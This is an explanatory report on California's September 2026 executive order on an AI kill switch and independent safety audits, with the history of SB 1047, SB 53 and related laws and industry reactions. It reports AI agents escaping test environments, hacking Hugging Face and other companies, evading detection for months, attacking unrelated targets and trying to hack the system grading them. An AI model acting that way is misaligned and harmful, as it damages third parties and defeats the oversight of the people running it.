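# Reactions to California's September 2026 order on an AI kill switch and safety audits

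## What the order asks for and why it was issued

On 18 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a set of instructions to state officials about the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The order brought forward the start of a new state programme for independent oversight of AI. It also gave officials until 16 November to advise the governor on four possible changes to state law, including a requirement that AI companies build a "kill switch", meaning a tested way to shut a model down in an emergency. The order did not require companies to do anything, although press accounts disagreed about this.

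The order concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which California law defines by the computing power used to train them. The state has unusual reach over the AI industry because so much of it is local. According to Newsom's preamble, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. He also wrote that federal action was not coming, and blamed the president and the leaders of Congress for the inaction.

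Much of the order depends on independent verifiers, outside organisations that check whether an AI company's safety claims and tests hold up, possibly by working inside the company. California statute calls such a body an "independent verification organization". Neither verifiers nor kill switches were new ideas in Sacramento. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, a report for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, Jeanne Kuang (2026) pointed out that some of the measures came from SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. She attributed his change of position to growing public alarm, and much of that alarm dated back to July.

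### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It reported the attack to the local police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models were responsible.

Time's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they attacked the systems running the test, got out of the closed environment and broke into a real company. OpenAI said in a statement that it was testing two models when the hack took place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

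Booth called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and added that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage. Observers told him it was the first real case of a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Researchers had long worried about such incidents. In July the models attacked a company on their own during a test their developer was running, whereas the more familiar worry is that criminals will misuse AI.

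OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. It discusses misalignment in training and evaluation (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), tampering with infrastructure, unauthorised communication, and how far OpenAI's safeguards covered internal tests. OpenAI therefore treated the episode as a problem of model behaviour as well as computer security.

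METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out an outside investigation and released its report the same day. California had no programme for independent checks at the time. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported for The Next Web that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage, and that OpenAI paid for them. METR therefore relied on the company it was investigating for a costly part of the work, though this is not evidence that it softened its findings.

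Kuang described several incidents in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, escaped testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other websites and companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both companies had disclosed such escapes.

In the order's preamble, Newsom cited AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols and hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months. He did not name any company. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. Another of his reasons to act was alarm within the AI industry, including calls for slower development. By mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made such a call, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with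 a public warning about human extinction.

### What California law already required

California had three relevant laws on the books when Newsom signed the order, two of them nine days old.

The oldest is SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in 2026. It grew out of a report by a group of AI researchers he convened in 2024. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It must publish the framework on its website and comply with it, as the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) notes. Developers must also give the state transparency reports, risk assessments and reports of "critical safety incidents".

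A developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside examiner to check whether it has. The company describes its tests, runs them and reports the results, and the public has to take its word that it did what it described. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wrote in a letter about one of the later bills that California had no general requirement for private-sector AI audits.

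SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, start to build a supply of people who could do such audits. The enacted text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that the state has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". California's Government Operations Agency will designate these auditors, and must decide how they apply, what criteria they must meet and when the state may suspend them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The grounds for suspension that the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation in an audit report and lapses in cybersecurity.

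Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether a verifier is free of operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The company may still pay the verifier at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Financial auditing works in roughly the same way and has the same weakness, since a verifier who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the company. To address this, SB 813 requires each verifier to report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that bears on its independence. The verifier may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

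Under one clause, the law cannot be read as requiring a developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of building or running an AI system in California. Undergoing an audit gives a company a modest benefit if it is later sued over harm from its system, because the audit counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. It requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report and must turn down work where a financial or business tie would impair their objectivity. They may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry,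 and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The Legislature loosened one safeguard in AB 1405 before passing it. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

All of these duties fall on the auditor. SB 813 and AB 1405 add no duties for a frontier developer that never commissions an audit. It would still publish its own account of its safety work, as SB 53 requires.

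### The order, clause by clause

The State of California's order has three operative clauses, and each gives the Government Operations Agency a task and a date.

Clause 1, which concerns SB 813, requires the agency to finish and publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. That is eight months before the statute's original deadline of 1 January 2028.

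Clause 2 also brings forward the deadline for the registry of auditors under AB 1405 by thirteen months, from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The clause covers only the agency's own work and does not change the date on which the law bars unregistered auditors from selling covered audits.

Both deadlines fall after Newsom's second and last term ends in January 2027, and his successor can amend or withdraw an executive order at will. If that happened, the later deadlines in the statutes would still stand.

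Clause 3 caused most of the argument. It required the agency to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom listed four proposals that the agency had to consider and allowed it to add others.

All large frontier developers would have to embed designated verifiers in their laboratories to conduct periodic audits and evaluations. This would make SB 813's voluntary scheme compulsory for those developers. Being on site matters because the July incident happened during a company's own testing, which outsiders cannot see unless the company lets them.

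Developers would need independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments they already have to file. The checks would follow standards that a verifier had found adequate. This wording suggests that the state would choose the verifiers, who would then decide what counts as a pass.

Developers would have to create a kill switch for frontier models, and a verifier would confirm on an ongoing basis that it works. Newsom put the term in quotation marks and did not define it. The order's text leaves open who could use the switch (the company, the verifier or a state official) and which copies of a model it would have to reach. Shutting down a model on the developer's own servers is a different task from shutting down copies that other people have downloaded or that have spread to machines outside the developer's control. Later proposals and criticisms differ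 on these points, so two people who both favour "a kill switch" may have different devices in mind.

**Wider reporting of incidents.** The state would update the definition of the critical safety incidents companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those large developers had recently disclosed. This suggests that the existing definition did not clearly cover an event like the one in July. The change is the least dramatic of the four proposals and probably the easiest to put into law, because it extends a duty companies already have. It also matters for the kill switch, because nobody will shut down a model they do not know has escaped, and by Newsom's account some of the misconduct had gone unnoticed for months.

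The on-site audits, document checks and kill switch tests all depend on designated verifiers, but the agency does not have to publish the criteria for designating them until May 2027. If the Legislature had adopted the proposals as soon as the recommendations arrived, companies would have had to admit inspectors before the state had settled how to choose them. This may be why the order also sped up the programme, though Newsom did not put it that way.

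### No new duty for companies

The order took effect immediately, but only within the state government, and it placed no new obligation on developers to have a kill switch. Its instructions go to an agency, and it presents the four proposals as possible "amendments to existing state laws", which only the Legislature, or voters through a ballot measure, can pass. Under a standard closing paragraph, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

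Several headlines overstated what the order did. Fox Business's headline, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026), could leave a reader thinking a mandate existed, although the summary beneath it correctly described the switch as proposed. The CalMatters headline, which referred to new safety rules "for state agencies", was also misleading, because the order set no such rules. Kuang's article makes clear that the agencies were to draft recommendations. CNN's headline, *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026), was the most accurate of the three because it used the word "consider".

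The laws of 9 September had caused the same confusion. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* implies that AI companies now had to undergo audits, but SB 813 expressly states that it does not require them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) has the more accurate title. The distinction matters for interpreting reactions to the order, because a company that welcomed it in September was welcoming a study and had not yet agreed to be inspected.

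### The advisers and the talk of a special session

Newsom named four people to advise on the recommendations on 23 September, five days after he signed the order. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

- Jason Goldman, who sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, led product work at Google and Twitter early on and was the first person to serve as chief digital officer at the White House.
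- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University who studies the governance of frontier technology, is a former senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute.

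Going by the positions the governor's office listed, none of them worked at a frontier developer. Their backgrounds are more in policy and institutions than in engineering large models, which may matter for technical questions such as whether a shutdown mechanism would work. The governor's office said the group would also engage with leading technical researchers on AI safety.

In their opening statements, the four advisers welcomed the project but were cautious about its content. Goldman counted the reliable shutdown of a model among "the hardest questions in AI safety governance". Nelson praised independent verification, auditing and mandatory transparency as durable mechanisms, and did not mention the kill switch. Reich talked about speeding up the science of AI testing, and Hadfield talked about the urgent need for accountable and independent oversight. The advisers were there partly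 to help determine whether a kill switch was feasible, and none of them said that it was.

The short deadline was also politically useful. On 17 September, the day before he signed the order, Newsom raised the possibility in Politico of a special legislative session, which a California governor can call to have lawmakers deal with a particular subject outside their regular calendar. Kuang noted that the recommendations, due on 16 November, could form the basis of such a session. She also described Newsom as a likely contender for the presidency in 2028, which gave him a reason to be seen acting on AI while Washington was not. The order does not mention a session or commit him to any action once the recommendations arrive. He would then have about seven weeks left in office to turn them into law.

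## The fight over SB 1047 in 2024

The California Legislature had already voted once for a kill switch and compulsory audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Most of the companies and groups that fought over the bill wrote letters detailing what they wanted. Some of its best-known critics wrote before lawmakers substantially amended the bill in mid-August, so those letters address an earlier version.

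### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to Newsom applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 calculations using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. The Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds from 2027, while the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

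The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, publish a safety protocol (similar to the safety frameworks SB 53 later required) and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

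Before training a covered model, a developer also had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. On a plain reading, the developer had to be able to stop everything running on its own servers, but not copies that someone had downloaded or stolen.

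The developer would control the kill switch and had to set out in its safety protocol when it would use it. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. No state official could trigger the switch directly, although the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. Companies that operate large computing clusters separately had to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using to train or run models, so in principle they could have acted even if the developer would not.

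SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor once a year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and checked whether the developer had met its duties, including the duty to have a shutdown capability. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request.

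The attorney general would enforce the bill by suing. If a violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek an injunction even if no harm had occurred.

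The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like such behaviour, but it is harder to say whether it raised the risk of a harm as large as those on the bill's list.

### Where the companies stood

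Anthropic was the most willing to negotiate. On 23 July 2024 it told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would support it if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety protocols and face liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions. Its own leaders had spent months on a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

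Anthropic's list of changes left the shutdown capability and the audits alone. A comparison with the final text shows how it fared on other points:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Dropped the division but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a developer's safety protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
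| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Dropped perjury from the compliance statement |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed enforcement but kept broad injunctions |
| Remove identity checks on cloud computing customers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
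| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept contractors in |

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this and did not endorse the bill. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) did raise concerns about the audits. It worried that the state could now issue binding rules for auditors, that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague language about reasonable care, and that audits done badly might miss the core safety questions. But it also recommended third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

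OpenAI came out against the bill the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, because the risks concerned national security and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It did not discuss the shutdown or audit clauses. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected to having the state attorney general and a state board enforce it, but its argument would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk.

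Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, although ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta. In Meta's letter, sent in June, deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

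Elon Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, disagreed with most of the industry. In a post on X that iSideWith reproduces, he wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill and compared AI to other risky products that governments regulate.

The trade groups opposed SB 1047, and one coalition objected specifically to the kill switch. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signers asked Newsom for a veto, listing "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among their complaints, along with liability and the identity checks on cloud customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, argued that the bill would weaken national security and the state's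 economy.

### Sponsors, employees and members of Congress

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to draft and promote it. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed the bill.

Some people who had built frontier models publicly disagreed with their current or former employers. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons,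 and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

The opposition in Congress was unusual because it came from Wiener's own party. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent him a letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She objected that the science of AI safety was immature and that the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on existing problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement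 reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

### The kill switch and open-weight models

The most detailed criticism of the shutdown clause came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the clause covered even copies of an original model outside the developer's control, because it mentioned control only for derivatives. The firm was disputing a letter of 1 July in which Wiener had told it that he never intended to cover such copies. The final text supports Wiener, because it applies the words "controlled by a developer" to the original model too.

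The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a back door in encryption. This is a serious concern if a developer builds a remote shutdown mechanism into every copy of a model, but the bill did not require that, and a developer might have complied by being able to cut off its own servers. The firm argued too that developers would have to put a switch in every model, since they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. This argument is weaker, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing power will usually know it.

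Lofgren predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But a business that reaches a model through the developer's servers already takes that risk. Her objection is stronger for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run, though the final bill did not require a switch for downloaded copies.

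The bill's critics had a stronger case when they argued that liability would discourage open-weight releases. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that companies like Meta would stop releasing weights, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of safe development but told Wiener that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

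Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice responded to the members of Congress on the sponsors' behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He pointed out that responsibility for an open model passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it. He added that the bill would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and open-source developers. Eight business and policy groups noted in the NetChoice (2024) letter that amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study.

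The $10 million rule also left the original developer with considerable responsibility. People can often remove a model's safeguards for far less than that, and the bill treated the resulting copy as a derivative of the original. It required the developer to consider such changes before release and take reasonable care to prevent them from creating unreasonable risks. Wiener was right that the bill did not ban open-weight models, but a cautious company might still have decided against releasing its most capable models because it could not take the weights back once they were public.

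### Responsibility for other people's misuse

NetChoice and its co-signers argued that even the amended bill had a basic flaw: "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted the law to punish people who do harm with AI. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build a bioweapon or carry out a large cyberattack.

Anthropic gave the clearest answer to this, even though it was asking for changes to the bill at the time. It accepted that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and so has a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This argument depends on how reliable the training is, and it is weaker for open-weight models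 because users can undo the training.

Wiener replied that people could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law, and that his bill added only a narrow power for the attorney general. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this because contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. Wiener also told investors in July that the attorney general could sue only after a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. The final bill went further, allowing penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and injunctions without any harm. But it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

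### State or federal rules

OpenAI argued for federal regulation partly on the grounds that federal agencies knew more than states about weapons and intelligence, and that states would compete with them for a small pool of specialists. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the new federal AI Safety Institute and several bills in Congress as signs of progress.

Wiener and Gandhi replied that Congress had shown little ability to act on technology. It had passed a law on TikTok but no general data privacy law. Gandhi added that Congress could override California whenever it chose. Under the bill, federal law would prevail in any conflict. Anthropic thought federal rules might be better in theory but doubted that Congress would pass them in time. Later events supported this side of the argument. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in September 2026 Newsom was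 still citing federal inaction as a reason for the state to act.

Lofgren, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also objected that there were no settled standards for measuring AI safety, so auditors would have nothing firm to check against. Lofgren overstated this when she wrote that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final bill only required them to consider such guidance, and Gandhi noted that the federal standards agency had published some in July 2024. But the lack of settled standards was a real problem. Anthropic, which had more experience writing and applying a safety protocol than most of the bill's critics, also said that best practices in the field were still a matter for research.

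### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). After the August amendments, the Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had enough yes votes to override a veto, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 needed.

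In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

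He did not mention shutdown or audits. His complaint about thresholds applied to every duty in the bill, and lawmakers could have redrawn the thresholds while keeping both requirements. His point about high-risk settings hardly applies to a kill switch, which stops the whole model however people are using it. His call for evidence comes closer to the critics' worries about audits, but he asked for a study of AI systems and their capabilities, and did not argue that auditors would be unable to do their job.

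Newsom's veto message did not commit him to opposing a kill switch or audits, so the order he signed in 2026 did not contradict his stated reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained to him about kill switches three weeks before the veto, and he may have shared its view without saying so in the message. He was less consistent about computing thresholds. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

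Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. He did not address the arguments about open-weight models or liability for misuse, beyond a general concern about curtailing innovation.

Lofgren commended the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener wrote that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote that Newsom had made it sound more demanding than it was. He thought the bill mostly required companies to have a safety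 policy, disclose it and follow it.

### What had changed by 2025

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three experts to help design a different approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their draft report, released in March 2025, included recommendations on evidence-based policymaking and on balancing transparency against security risks, according to the California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025).

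Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure and left out the shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report serious incidents in most cases, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested in 2024.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the Legislature passed it. It still preferred federal rules but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for them. OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor opposed it as openly as it had opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the law as a path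 towards harmonised federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

Other opponents changed their positions less. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress both asked for a veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and also lobbied against SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for startups but still objected to states regulating how companies develop AI models. By the end of 2025, the large developers had become more willing to accept a state law on catastrophic risk, but the one they accepted required neither a kill switch nor audits.

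## AI company leaders' calls for oversight and a slower pace

In the ten days before Newsom signed the order, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about AI, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. The German public radio report *Kalifornien prüft "Notschalter" für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) mentioned these calls for oversight. *Kalifornien plant "kill switch" für künstliche Intelligenz* (ntv, 2026), published the same day, contrasted the company leaders' worries with President Trump's rejection of regulation.

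Company leaders made these calls before the order, so they were not responding to it. They also asked for different things. A leader could want slower development without wanting new laws, or want federal laws without wanting California to write its own.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years, which AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported on 9 September. He accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). About 100 million people saw his posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

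Coxon blamed competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. He gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company for money, though it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Trent reports that Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Nobody can reliably calculate such a number, but Hubinger led research meant to prevent the disaster Coxon described and, unlike Coxon, still worked at Anthropic.

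The warnings reached Congress quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, for Axios, that by 13 September, 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators were pleading with House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

### Earlier calls from inside the companies

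The idea of slowing down had been circulating in the industry since at least June. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than the governments that would have to deal with it. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of buying time, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops any company or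 country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the technical means or the institutions to slow everyone at once.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, three days after the first reports of Coxon's resignation, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the staff statement: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that if left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

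Amodei's other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. He described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed members for the group and tried to hack the system grading its performance. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

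The July incident showed that AI agents can behave in the way this forecast describes, but not how soon they could do so on such a scale. That depends on how quickly their hacking skills improve and how well defenders keep up, and a single incident provides little evidence about either. Amodei's claim that the problem was not confined to OpenAI had a firmer basis, since Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own.

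He also said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause, which go back to an open letter in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do show faults that researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two to work on them, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

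Amodei did not want companies to halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
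2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Until governments did so, nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its commitment.

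The second step needs government support because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a deal to hold back products could look like a cartel even if the motive was safety. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic's research institute suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

The third step matters because Amodei limited how far the other two could go. He argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security. If the lead is less than a year, democracies cannot gain the extra year or two he hoped for unless China also slows down.

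None of the three steps includes a kill switch or specifies whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. The evaluators would do much of an auditor's work, but continuously and from inside the company. Newsom signed his order six days later, directing officials to consider almost the same arrangement. The main difference is that the state would designate the verifiers, whereas a company making a voluntary commitment can choose its own.

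Amodei also conceded that although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. California's existing law, SB 53, relies on the same kind of company reporting.

### Who agreed and who refused

Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, writing "Dario is right" on X. According to Berkowitz, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed 90 minutes later, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman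 of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

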